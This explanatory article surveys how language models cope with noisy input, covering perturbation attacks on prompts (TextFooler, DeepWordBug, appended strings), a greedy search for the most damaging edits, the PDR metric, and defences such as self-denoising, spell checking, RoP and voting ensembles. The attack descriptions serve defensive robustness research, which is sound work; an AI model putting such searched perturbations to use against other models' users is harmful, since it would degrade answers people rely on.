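# Making language models robust to noisy input: the methods and how to compare them fairly

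## Noisy input and how its damage is measured

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. People use such models to sort reviews, translate documents and answer questions. The text they supply often contains typing errors, odd wording and mistakes made by scanners or speech recognisers. Robustness is the ability to perform as well on such text as on clean text. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Kumar and Mishra (2025), defines it more broadly as consistent performance, reliability and adherence to intended behaviour when inputs, contexts or data vary.

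A perturbation is a change to the input (a typo, a swapped word, an added phrase, a rewording) meant to leave the requested task the same. The text before the change is the clean input. The three main responses to perturbations are to repair the text before the model carries out the task, to run the model on several versions of the text and combine the answers, and to train the model to be less affected by noise. Comparing these methods requires a way to produce noise and a way to measure the damage it does.

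### What a typo changes inside a model

Software splits the input into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and gives each a number from a fixed vocabulary. A misspelling usually changes the split, so a word that is normally one token becomes several unfamiliar fragments. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and transforms these vectors layer by layer. The vectors between input and output are called hidden representations. A typo does harm when it shifts these representations far enough to change the answer.

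Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a particular task by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts its parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour). Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* that adjusting every parameter for every task is impractical. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adjusts far fewer numbers. It keeps each original matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the shorter side of each thin matrix is 64, training adjusts about 524,000 numbers instead of W's 16.8 million.

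### Instruction and sample

An input usually consists of an instruction, which states the task and stays the same throughout, and a sample, which is the individual item to process, such as one film review. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of damaged instructions, calls the instruction the prompt, P, and the sample x. The model receives P followed by x. The "few-shot" format puts some solved examples between them, and the "zero-shot" format has none.

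Noise in a test sample affects only the model's answer to that sample. PromptRobust uses 872 test items from SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, so a typo that makes the model get one item wrong lowers accuracy by about 0.11 percentage points. A typo in the instruction appears with all 872 items, and if it makes the model misunderstand the task, every answer can be wrong.

An attacker would try to maximise a different quantity when targeting a sample than when targeting the instruction. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output f gets further from the correct answer y, and let δ be the change to the text. To attack a single sample x, the attacker looks for a δ that makes L(f(x + δ), y) large. To attack the instruction P, the attacker looks for one δ, added to P, that makes the sum of the losses over the whole dataset large.

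The application determines whether noise in the instructions or in the samples is the bigger concern. A developer typically writes an instruction once and can proofread it, whereas thousands of samples come from strangers. Errors in instructions are rarer, but each one does more damage.

### One instruction, five versions

*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) shows a sentiment instruction before and after two automatic attacks. The table adds another wording from the paper's set of instructions, and two lines made with PromptRobust's recipes for adding text to the same instruction.

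| Change | Resulting instruction |
|---|---|
| None (clean) | Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative': |
| Character edits (DeepWordBug) | Evaluane the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it as 'positive' or 'negative': |
| Word substitution (TextFooler) | Estimating the emotion of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative': |
| Added text (CheckList) | Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative': LKF0FZxMZ4 |
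| Added text (StressTest) | Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative': and true is true |
| Rephrasing | Please identify the emotional tone of this passage: 'positive' or 'negative'? |

DeepWordBug inserts, deletes and substitutes characters. Zhu and colleagues limit it to an edit distance of 30, meaning at most 30 single-character changes to the original text. TextFooler replaces words with others that have similar word vectors. To keep the meaning close, Zhu and colleagues require a similarity of at least 0.6 between the original word and its replacement, and at least 0.84 between the original text and the altered one, on scales where 1 means identical.

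The added-text attacks in PromptRobust leave the original words unchanged. CheckList appends a random string of ten letters and digits, and StressTest appends an irrelevant truism either once or five times. To test rephrasing, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 write instructions in six other languages, then used Google Translate to translate them into English.

Altering an instruction may change the task, especially when words are substituted. One PromptRobust example changes "calculate the answer" to "calculate the sum", which is a different request for most mathematics problems. Five evaluators compared 100 of the altered instructions with their originals and found at least 85% acceptable. They rejected one that said to "pause" between 'positive' and 'negative' where the original said "choose", and a failure on that instruction arguably shouldn't count against the model.

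### Natural, random and searched noise

Noise in a test set can be natural or synthetic. Natural noise consists of errors that real users, speech recognisers or scanners produce. It is the most realistic kind but also the hardest to use, because somebody has to work out what the clean text would have been. Random synthetic noise comes from a rule, such as "alter a random 3% of the characters". It is easy to produce, and the clean version is always available, but it doesn't reproduce the patterns in real typing errors, which depend on the keyboard and the writer's habits.

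An optimiser finds searched perturbations by trying many candidate changes on the model under test and keeping those that reduce its performance most. Agrawal and colleagues adapt a greedy search from TextAttack, an open-source toolkit. The search runs as follows.

1. Take the clean instruction as the current version and set a budget of queries, each query being the test of one candidate.
2. Apply every available edit to the current version, one at a time, to get a list of candidates.
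3. Discard candidates that break the constraints. Here the class labels ('positive', 'negative') and stop words such as "the" and "of" must survive untouched.
4. Score the remaining candidates, as many as the budget allows, by how far each lowers the model's performance.
5. Make the most damaging candidate the current version and return to step 2. Stop when the budget runs out or no permitted edit remains.

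Suppose the clean instruction gives 80% accuracy, and three first-round candidates give 79%, 78% and 73%. The search keeps the 73% candidate, which contains, say, the typo "Evaluane". In the second round it tries further edits on top of that typo, and adding "clahsify" lowers accuracy to 66%.

The search is greedy, meaning it keeps the most damaging single edit from each round and never reconsiders it. It will probably miss pairs of edits that are harmless alone but do severe damage together. The algorithm as printed also accepts each round's most damaging candidate even when it does less damage than the version it replaces. The damage it finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst case within the permitted edits.

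Many theorists care about the worst case. Zhang and colleagues formally define robustness using the maximum, over all allowed perturbations, of three terms: the loss on the clean input, the loss on the perturbed input, and a distance between the two results. They then seek the parameters that minimize this maximum. Random noise instead estimates the damage from a typical perturbation. Users don't search for the most damaging misspelling, so the performance drop under searched perturbations is a poor guide to the drop an operator should expect in ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues present their attacks as a simulation of plausible user errors. That description is reasonable for the individual edits, but much less so for the search that selects them.

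### Counting the damage

Take the search that pushed accuracy from 80% to 66%. The absolute drop is the plain difference, 14 percentage points. The performance drop rate, or PDR, is the share of clean accuracy lost:

PDR = 1 − (perturbed accuracy ÷ clean accuracy) = 1 − 66/80 = 0.175

The example is realistic. Agrawal and colleagues tested two undefended models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large, whose clean accuracy averaged 80.1%. Their average PDR was 0.174 under TextFooler and 0.077 under DeepWordBug.

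Zhu and colleagues introduced PDR because their tasks use different metrics and have different baseline scores. The same formula works with accuracy for classification, F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) for reading comprehension, and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for translation. PDR is sometimes negative, which means that the model did better with the perturbed instruction than with the clean one.

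PDR doesn't show the accuracy a model started from. A fall from 80% to 66% and a fall from 40% to 33% both give a PDR of 0.175, although the first loses twice as many correct answers. PDR also takes no account of guessing. Random guessing gets 50% on a balanced two-way task, so a model that falls from 80% to 50% does no better than chance, yet its PDR is only 0.375.

When evaluating a defence, Agrawal and colleagues compute both clean and perturbed accuracy with the defence switched on. A defence that lowers clean accuracy can therefore have a misleadingly low PDR. For example, 70% clean and 63% perturbed accuracy gives a PDR of 0.10, although 63% is worse than the 66% in the example without any defence. The risk is small in their data because every method stays within about a point of the undefended model's clean accuracy.

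Two further measures suit rephrasing, where no version counts as the clean one. A template is one wording and layout of an instruction. The best-to-worst template gap is the difference between a model's highest and lowest scores across a set of templates, and the worst-template score is the lowest of those scores. Suppose one model scores between 70% and 90% depending on the template, and another scores between 60% and 62%. The second model has a much smaller gap, 2 points rather than 20, but scores lower with every template, so the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Both measures also depend on how many templates the tester tries, because an extra template can lower the minimum score but never raise it.

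### PromptRobust and the first benchmarks

Early tests of this kind damaged samples. AdvGLUE, from 2021, is a fixed collection of perturbed items from standard language tasks. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues damaged the instructions instead in PromptRobust. For each dataset and model, they wrote 40 instructions, kept the three best of each of four types, and ran seven attacks on them. This produced 4,788 adversarial instructions over 13 datasets. Their related software library, PromptBench, later supplied instructions to other studies, including that of Agrawal and colleagues.

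Word substitution did the most harm, with an average PDR of 0.31 for TextFooler and 0.33 for BertAttack. The paper reports 39% for word-level attacks in its introduction but 33% in its results section. Average PDR was 0.22 for translated rephrasings, 0.17 for DeepWordBug, 0.12 for CheckList and 0.11 for StressTest. Excluding instructions that human judges found unacceptable lowered TextFooler's PDR only to 0.29, so altered meaning does not explain most of the loss. Few-shot instructions lost less performance than zero-shot ones, with a PDR of 0.21 against 0.33 or 0.34.

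These averages can mislead because the standard deviations are about as large as the means or larger, and two models account for much of the total. Vicuna-13B had an average PDR of 0.69 and Llama2-13B-chat 0.51, against 0.08 for both UL2 and GPT-4. Vicuna was hardly doing the tasks even with clean instructions. It got 21% on SST-2, where guessing would get about half, so its high PDR is weak evidence about the effect of noise. GPT-4's PDR understates the damage because searching on GPT-4 itself was too expensive, so it was tested with instructions that the search had found for ChatGPT.

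Attacks transferred from another model are weak. TextFooler instructions found on Flan-T5-large reduced that model's performance by 20%, while the most damaging ones found on ChatGPT reduced it by 4%. Much of the damage therefore comes from perturbations being fitted to the particular model they were found on, rather than from the misspelt or substituted words themselves. These models are several years old, so the sizes of the losses do not describe current systems.

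Another experiment damaged both the instructions and the samples. GPT-4 scored 81.5% when both were clean and 66.9% when only the samples came from AdvGLUE. When the instructions were also altered, the score fell to 10.7% with TextFooler and 64.3% with DeepWordBug. Some two-way tasks ended at 0%, far below guessing, which suggests that the model had stopped giving usable labels. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhu and colleagues describe such outputs, including "None of the above choices" in reply to a sentiment question. A benchmark counts that reply as wrong, but an operator could catch it more easily than a confident wrong label.

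### Typos in messages from patients

In medicine, the samples are messages from patients, who cannot be expected to proofread. In *The Medium is the Message* (ACM FAccT 2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested how changes in style and formatting affect the advice models give.

Gourabathina and colleagues used 61 synthetic cancer cases with patient questions and 147 health posts from Reddit, after removing cases in which gender matters clinically. They made nine altered versions of each. The typo version inserts or replaces letters at a random 3% of positions, and the whitespace version inserts one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions. Others change gender markers, capitals, punctuation or tone. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each message three times. A smaller model then extracted each reply's recommendations on whether the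 patient should manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether to allocate a resource such as a laboratory test.

These models give varying answers even to identical input, so the team ran the clean messages through them again and reported only the change beyond that variation. Many robustness studies lack this control. Typos changed the advice on managing at home 7.0 percentage points more often than resampling did, and the advice on visits 3.1 points more often. For stray whitespace, the figures were 6.4 and 0.9. Colourful language had the largest effect, changing the advice on managing at home 12.9 points more often.

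Those figures count changes in both directions, but MIT News, the university's own outlet, misreads them in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* as a rise of 7 to 9% in suggestions to self-manage. The paper measures reductions in care separately. On the question of whether patients should manage at home, typos increased these reductions by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, while whitespace produced a significant increase of 3.6 points. Where clinicians' judgements were available for comparison, the rate of wrongly reduced care on that question rose by 1.8 points with typos and 3.1 points with whitespace.

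Overall accuracy on these messages did not change. Errors towards too much care and too little care can cancel out in an average, so PDR can be near zero even when much of the advice has changed, some of it dangerously. In a separate test on 1,333 diagnostic cases, presented as written vignettes or as conversations, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 7.5 with typos and 6.7 to 9.1 with whitespace. The paper describes these figures only as changes relative to baseline, so they could be either percentage points or percentages of clean accuracy. At a clean accuracy of 80%, a drop of 7 percentage points would be a PDR of 0.0875.

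The typos are random synthetic noise and look artificial, such as "feWw" for "few" and "somekthing" for "something". Their rates were tuned to be realistic yet noticeable, and natural human perturbations were left for future work. Clinicians' labels covered 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

A follow-up paper, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten physicians, who gave 7,356 judgements, this time changing only gender and tone. GPT-4o started at 91.7% accuracy, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, and lost 10.1 points when the patient's tone became colourful. To check that the rewrites had not altered the medical question, the researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the change. On those cases GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average and Qwen2.5-32B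 lost 13.0, while MedGemma-27B lost 1.3. Unlike in the earlier study, the models' errors leaned towards unnecessary care, often more so after a perturbation.

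## Repairing the text before the model answers

Repair is the most direct of the three responses to noisy input. A repairer estimates the clean text from the perturbed text and passes that estimate to the answering model, which is left unchanged.

Repair is unusually easy to adopt because it changes only the input text. An operator who rents a model over the internet often can't change its parameters, but can always change the text it receives. The same repairer also keeps working when the operator switches to another model. People can also check the repaired text against the original. If a patient's misspelt "hypotention" comes out as "hypertension", a clinician who compares the two texts can catch the mistake, whereas a human reader can't interpret a shift in a model's hidden representations. The value of these advantages depends on how often the repairer guesses correctly.

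### Self-denoising in a single pass

In self-denoising, a language model repairs the text. Agrawal and colleagues (ICLR 2025 workshop) repair only the instruction and leave the samples unchanged. They give the model a meta-prompt, an instruction about how to treat another instruction. In it, they tell the model that an attack may have altered the sentence and ask it to return only the unaltered version, without changing any word on a list of protected words. Three examples follow, each pairing a damaged instruction with its clean original, and then comes the instruction to repair.

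The ban on other output is meant to stop the model from following the text instead of correcting it, which could easily happen because the text is itself a request, such as "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text". In a classification task, the protected words would include the labels, because the scoring program looks for those exact words. If a repair changed 'positive' to 'favourable', correct answers could be counted as errors.

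All three worked examples come from MNLI, a standard task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Examples drawn from several tasks gave worse results in validation. One damaged instruction begins "Uncovering whether the made coupling of condemns revealed entailment, neutral, or contradiction". The clean original begins "Identify whether the given pair of sentences demonstrates entailment, neutral, or contradiction". The attack replaced "sentences" with "condemns", which is roughly a synonym only in the legal sense of the word. In another example, "given sentences" became "offered penalty". None of the three contains a typing error, yet the method repaired misspelt instructions more successfully than reworded ones.

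### Repeating the repair

The iterative form feeds each repair back in for another pass. If f is one pass and x₀ is the damaged instruction, the system computes x₁ = f(x₀), then x₂ = f(x₁), and so on. It stops when a pass returns its input unchanged, or after five passes. The model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so the same input should give the same output. Once a pass changes nothing, further passes would change nothing either.

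This table uses the sentiment instruction after DeepWordBug's character edits as its example. The outputs are only illustrative, because Agrawal and colleagues do not print their models' repairs.

| Stage | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Start | Evaluane the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it as 'positive' or 'negative': |
| After pass 1 | Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it as 'positive' or 'negative': |
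| After pass 2 | Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative': |
| After pass 3 | No change, so the process stops |

Here a single pass would have left "clahsify" in place.

TextFooler's version of the same instruction, "Estimating the emotion of the given text and classify it", is harder to repair because every word in it is a real word. A first pass might correct the grammar to "Estimate the emotion", and a second might change nothing. The process would then stop without recovering the word "sentiment". The text may still be wrong when the model finds nothing more to correct. On average, the extra passes raised the reduction in PDR slightly, from 41.7% to 44.3%.

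### Training a model to repair

Supervised denoising fine-tunes the repairer on pairs of perturbed and clean text. Agrawal and colleagues add LoRA matrices to the query and value projections, two of the components that control how information passes between tokens. They give the model the same meta-prompt and worked examples in training as in use. Training makes ten passes through the data in batches of four, for about 7,200 updates. The resulting model can also repair text iteratively, which reduced average PDR by 59.2%.

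The training set, AdvMix, contains 2,882 pairs. Of these, 2,530 (88%) come from AdvGLUE, the benchmark of perturbed samples, and cover duplicate-question detection on Quora, MNLI, and RTE, a smaller task similar to MNLI. The other 352 are instructions from PromptBench for MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task. So most of the training text consists of samples, although the model is tested on repairing instructions.

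None of these tasks appears in the test, which uses grammar judgements (CoLA), question answering (QNLI) and film reviews (SST-2). But both attacks used in the test, TextFooler and DeepWordBug, are among the eleven whose output AdvMix includes. The results therefore show that trained repair carries over to instructions for new tasks, but not whether it carries over to new kinds of noise, which an operator whose users dictate their messages would need to know.

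Another possible weakness is that AdvMix may contain no pairs in which both texts are clean, since Agrawal and colleagues mention none. If so, every training example requires a change, even though much real input needs none. That might explain why accuracy on clean instructions was 79.1% with the trained repairer, compared with 80.0% for untrained self-denoising and 80.1% with no repair. The difference is small and could have other causes.

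### Perplexity smoothing

Agrawal and colleagues also tested a repairer that never asks a model for the intended text. Perplexity smoothing searches for the wording to which a language model assigns the highest probability. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a particular model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens))

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Typos usually raise perplexity, because the tokens in a misspelling like "clahsify" rarely follow one another in ordinary text.

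1. Delete each word in turn, skipping stop words and class labels, and measure the change in perplexity. The words with the largest effect rank highest.
2. Replace the top-ranked word with a blank.
3. Have a masked language model, which fills blanks using the words on both sides, propose five fillers.
4. Compute the perplexity of each resulting version and keep the five lowest.
5. Blank out the next-ranked word in the versions that remain and repeat, for up to ten words.

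Keeping several versions at once is called beam search. With five versions and five fillers for each, every round after the first compares 25 candidates. GPT-2, a model from 2019, computes the perplexities, and a small model called DistilRoBERTa fills the blanks.

The trouble starts when the blank replaces the damaged word. "Evaluane" is wrong, but seven of its eight letters match "Evaluate", and the method throws that evidence away. A little probability theory shows what this costs. Let t be the text received and c a candidate for the clean text. By Bayes' rule,

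P(c | t) ∝ P(c) × P(t | c)

P(c) is the probability that somebody would write c, and P(t | c) is the probability that noise would turn c into t. Suppose that "Describe" has a probability of 0.3 at the start of the instruction and "Evaluate" has 0.2, and that a typist turns "Evaluate" into "Evaluane" once in a thousand times and "Describe" into "Evaluane" once in a billion. The product of the two probabilities is then much larger for "Evaluate". Low perplexity corresponds to P(c) alone, so choosing the word with the lowest perplexity would give "Describe".

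Smoothing can also damage correct words. In the clean sentiment instruction, only "Evaluate", "sentiment", "given", "text" and "classify" are neither stop words nor labels, so a limit of ten blanks lets smoothing blank out all five. Replacing "sentiment" with "quality", for example, gives "Evaluate the quality of the given text", which is fluent but sets a different task.

In the experiments, the models did worse with smoothing than with no repair. PDR rose from 0.174 to 0.182 under TextFooler and from 0.077 to 0.110 under DeepWordBug. The rise was larger for character edits, where the surviving letters are most informative. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a weak filler model could have done similar harm.

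### Spell checkers

An ordinary spell checker has roughly the opposite weakness, because it uses the letters of the damaged word and ignores the rest of the sentence. In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) tested pyspellchecker, a free dictionary-based tool. They say it finds all the dictionary words within two single-character edits of each unknown word and picks the one most common in a large body of English.

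A spell checker can miscorrect a typo such as "clahsify". "Classify" is one edit away and "clarify" is two, so both are candidates, and a checker that went by frequency alone would pick the more common word. A spell checker also finds no error in "coupling of condemns", because each word is in the dictionary.

Mu and colleagues ran the spell checker on two sets of mathematical word problems, SingleEq and MultiArith, and on CSQA, a set of common-sense questions. GPT-3.5-turbo then answered them. The table compares its accuracy after spell checking with its accuracy after RoP, the team's own method, which repairs text with a language model.

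| Noise | Dataset | No repair | Spell checker | RoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled or changed letters | SingleEq | 89.2% | 86.4% | 95.3% |
| Shuffled or changed letters | MultiArith | 87.0% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| Shuffled or changed letters | CSQA | 56.9% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Look-alike symbols | SingleEq | 88.0% | 91.9% | 95.1% |
| Look-alike symbols | MultiArith | 85.3% | 91.2% | 92.3% |
| Look-alike symbols | CSQA | 70.8% | 72.3% | 74.9% |

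The spell checker helped in five of six cases and did harm in the other. Mu and colleagues attribute the harm to the tool replacing words in the problem with irrelevant dictionary entries. The average gain was about 3 points, which is respectable for a free program that needs no language model. Any more elaborate repairer ought to beat that gain to justify its price.

### RoP

RoP (Robustness of Prompting) repairs the sample and has two stages. For the correction stage, GPT-4o makes noisy versions of some training questions. A language model then receives the noisy and clean versions in pairs and writes an instruction for turning the noisy versions into the clean ones. For character errors, the instruction was "Correct the spelling errors and improve the readability of the text", with a reminder to keep the meaning and the answer choices. In the guidance stage, a model uses corrected questions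 and their answers to write a second instruction for solving the problems.

Only the correction stage repairs the text, so the gains in the table overstate the effect of repair. Mu and colleagues ran the stages separately on two types of noise and three datasets. Correction alone raised accuracy by 4.4 points on average, about two thirds of the 6.5 points gained by full RoP. On one dataset, GSM8K, the guidance stage may have added nothing. With character errors, correction alone scored 73.8%, while full RoP scored 73.9% in that experiment and 72.9% in the main results.

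They also tried having the model correct the question and answer it in a single call. Accuracy was lower than with no repair in four of the six cases, the same in one, and higher in one. Separating the two steps seems to matter, at least for GPT-3.5-turbo.

For AQUA, a set of algebra questions, Mu and colleagues list a different correction instruction for each type of noise, which gave RoP an advantage in these tests that a live system would lack. When the noise is irrelevant statements added to the question, the instruction calls for "removing any extraneous details that do not impact the primary question". The operator of a live system would not know in advance what was wrong with a message, so they would need one general instruction or some way to identify the type of noise.

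Repairing text by deleting details is risky. It worked well on six arithmetic datasets, where irrelevant statements cut average accuracy from 84.3% to 58.9% and RoP brought it back to 74.0%. But on CSQA, the same noise lowered accuracy only from 77.6% to 74.8%, and RoP lowered it further, to 70.8%.

### BATprompt

BATprompt, from *Robustness-aware Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), searches for an instruction that gives good results on noisy samples. It often appears alongside repair methods, but it doesn't repair the samples. A language model first rewrites clean samples so that performance drops while the meaning stays close. It then describes how the noisy samples differ from the originals and uses that description to rewrite the instruction. The system keeps the rewrite that scores best on a validation set and repeats the cycle five times. Shi and colleagues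 call the description a "gradient", after the calculation used in training to adjust a model's parameters. Because the description is text, the method needs no access to the parameters.

For film reviews, the search produced an instruction to judge the sentiment "even if there are mistakes in spelling and typos". Other results were odder, such as an instruction to put nonsensical text under "Other" when the task was to sort news into four categories that didn't include it.

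In a revised version of the paper, Shi and colleagues rename the method PGO and compare it with a handwritten instruction on six classification datasets, each with two groups of noise. The handwritten instruction averaged 72.9%. The paper reports an average of 73.2% for PGO, but the twelve scores it lists average 74.3%. The gain on classification is small with either figure, at 0.3 or 1.4 percentage points.

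### Objections from supporters of training

In *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that repairing the text first is the wrong approach and that models should instead be trained to resist noise. They object that repair makes the system slower and more expensive, lets errors cascade from one stage to the next, and adds a component the system then depends on. These are mostly arguments from principle. Their headline result compares their training method with another one, CoIN, so it provides little evidence about repair.

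The objection about delay is stronger for samples than for instructions. An operator can save a repaired instruction and reuse it, so even five passes add almost no time per answer, though proofreading would often work as well. Each new sample needs its own repair before the model can begin to answer. On AQUA, RoP used 1.74 to 3.00 times as many tokens as plain prompting. Yang and colleagues extend the objection to BATprompt, but that method finishes its search in advance and adds no repair step when a sample arrives.

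The spell checker on SingleEq and RoP on CSQA both show that cascading errors happen, but the net effect is what matters to an operator. If noise causes 14 extra wrong answers in every hundred, and repair fixes ten of those but spoils two others, the operator gains eight correct answers. Protected words prevent some of the spoiling. Giving the answering model both the original and the repaired text would be another safeguard, since a bad correction wouldn't erase the evidence, but neither Agrawal and colleagues nor Mu and colleagues tested this. In medicine, where one altered word can reverse the advice, a net gain might not be enough unless a person checks the changes.

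Repair methods differ in what they need beyond the answering model. Self-denoising needs only a second call to that model. Supervised denoising needs access to a model's parameters, but the operator can train a separate open model to do the repair and leave the answering model unchanged. RoP relied on GPT-4o to write the instructions that GPT-3.5-turbo then used. When Mu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo write them instead, the average gain over five types of noise and three datasets fell from 6.3 points to 3.7. On that evidence, a good part of RoP's benefit came from using a stronger model to write the instructions.

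## Combining answers from several versions of the input

Ensembling runs the model on several versions of an input and combines the answers, usually by majority vote. Mistakes that differ from version to version tend to cancel out, whereas a repair method gives the model only one reading of the text, and nothing later corrects that reading if it is wrong. If the ensemble's versions are made by hiding random words, it is also possible to prove a limit on the harm that a given number of changed words can do, which none of the repair methods offers.

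### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a model classifies five versions of a film review and each answer has a 70% chance of being right. Suppose also that the answers are independent, so a mistake on one version makes a mistake on another no more likely. The majority is right when at least three answers are right:

P(majority right) = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four answers are right. Voting raises accuracy from 70% to 83.7%, and with enough versions accuracy would approach 100%.

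Much of that gain depends on the answers being independent. If the versions are so alike that all five answers coincide in half the cases, voting in those cases is no better than using a single answer, and overall accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 83.7% = 76.8%. Adding more versions could not raise it above 85%, because accuracy would stay at 70% in the half where the answers coincide.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the general formula. For N answers with accuracy p and average pairwise correlation ρ (0 for unrelated answers, 1 for answers that are always right or wrong together), the share of right answers has variance

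p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0, this variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, but with any fixed positive ρ it levels off at p(1 − p)ρ. The formula also gives an effective number of voters, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). In the example with coinciding answers, ρ is 0.5, so five answers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

Voting can also lower accuracy. If each of five independent answers is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time. Voting can still help when many different answers are possible. On an arithmetic problem, 40% of the answers may be right while no single wrong number gets more than 10%, and the right number then usually wins. In sentiment classification, all wrong votes go to the same label because there is only one wrong label.

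Voting can lower overall accuracy even when the model's average accuracy is above 50%. A model that is right 90% of the time on two thirds of the reviews and 30% of the time on the rest averages 70%. Five votes give 99.1% on the easy reviews and 16.3% on the hard ones, or 71.5% overall. As the number of votes grows, however, overall accuracy approaches 66.7%, which is worse than a single answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states the general result for repeated samples from one model, which is that accuracy converges to the share of items on which the right answer is the model's most common one.

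An ensemble needs versions of the input on which the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, and the model's mistakes need to occur on different examples from one version to another.

### How often errors coincide

The best-known successful use of voting is self-consistency, in which a model works through the same question several times with some randomness and the most common final answer is chosen. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), it raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points. Such problems are well suited to voting because faulty working can lead to many different wrong numbers, which splits the votes for wrong answers.

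Voting works much less well on multiple-choice questions with one tempting wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weak models outvoting strong ones may also explain some of the shortfall.

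Picking better models doesn't necessarily help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors coincide more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses models whose errors have a common cause. If each model is right 70% of the time, and the common cause accounts for half of the variation in the hidden score that determines whether each one errs, then by the paper's formula combining even an unlimited number of them would give only 77.1% accuracy.

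An operator can also change the number of votes needed for a decision. If wrongly telling a patient to stay at home is worse than causing an unnecessary visit, the operator might require four votes out of five before advising the patient to stay. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a statistical model to votes from 28 language models on four tasks and shows that the best threshold depends on how strongly the errors are correlated, as well as on how harmful each kind of error is.

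### Five repairs and a vote

Agrawal and colleagues include an ensemble in their study of damaged instructions. They give the model the damaged instruction with the same denoising prompt as in self-denoising, and the model writes five repaired versions. To make the repairs differ, they set the temperature to 1, so the model draws each token at random according to its probability. The model then answers every sample once with each version, and the most common label becomes the final answer. Ties can't occur because the tasks have two labels and the number of votes is odd.

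The method therefore repairs the input several times with added randomness, then takes a vote. It reduced average PDR less than a single greedy repair did, but this is only weak evidence against ensembles without repair.

Based on the vote arithmetic, it may have done no better for two reasons. First, sampling sometimes picks a poorer wording than greedy decoding would, so the individual versions may be worse. Second, faults that come from the damaged text, such as TextFooler's "emotion" for "sentiment", are likely to recur in most of the five repairs, and a vote can't remove them. Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how often the five versions failed together, so this explanation is a guess.

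The vote also takes more computation. For the 872 film reviews that PromptRobust uses, it needs 4,360 answers instead of 872, plus the five repairs. Iterative self-denoising needs only one answer per review.

### Several templates for one task

A developer can build an ensemble without repairing the input by writing several templates for the same task. *Mind Your Format* (2024) found that ensembles of five templates raised accuracy for every model and prediction method it tested, and in most cases reduced the variation caused by the choice of template. Smaller ensembles were less stable and sometimes lost accuracy when they included a poor template.

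In early experiments for that paper, picking the most common label worked badly on tasks with many classes. With dozens of classes, five votes can easily split five ways. One alternative is to average the probabilities that the model assigns to each class, which takes account of how confident the model is in each answer. If two templates give "positive" a probability of 55% and a third gives it 10%, a vote picks "positive" by two to one, but the average is 40%, so averaging picks "negative". Averaging requires access to the probabilities, which an operator who rents a model may not have.

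Template ensembles protect against an unlucky wording of the instruction. They offer less protection against a typo in the sample, because the same typo appears in all five inputs and is likely to cause the same mistake in each. An ensemble has to vary either the sample or the model to deal with noisy samples.

### Combining different models

Models with different vocabularies split a misspelling into different tokens, so a typo that causes an error in one model might not cause one in another. One way to combine such models is to average their next-token probabilities at each step. The system then needs a map from each assistant model's tokens to a main model's tokens, and these maps contain errors.

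CoRE, which Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025) present in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, reduces the influence of token probabilities that are far from the average across models. For each token it computes δ, the gap between an assistant model's probability and the average over all the models, and multiplies the assistant's probability by exp(−δ/σ), where σ is 0.5. A gap of 0.1 leaves 82% of the probability, and a gap of 0.6 leaves 30%. A second weight, applied to whole models, favours those that stay close to the average and concentrate their probability on few tokens.

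One of the paper's examples is a question about what the adrenal gland produces, with "epinephrine" as the expected answer. After the system had written "epineph", one model predicted "rine" as the continuation, but the map had wrongly matched that fragment to an "r" that starts a new word. The plain ensemble therefore went wrong, while CoRE gave the mismatched token less weight and completed the word. Another model, used on its own, answered "adrenaline", which the test marked as wrong although it is the same hormone.

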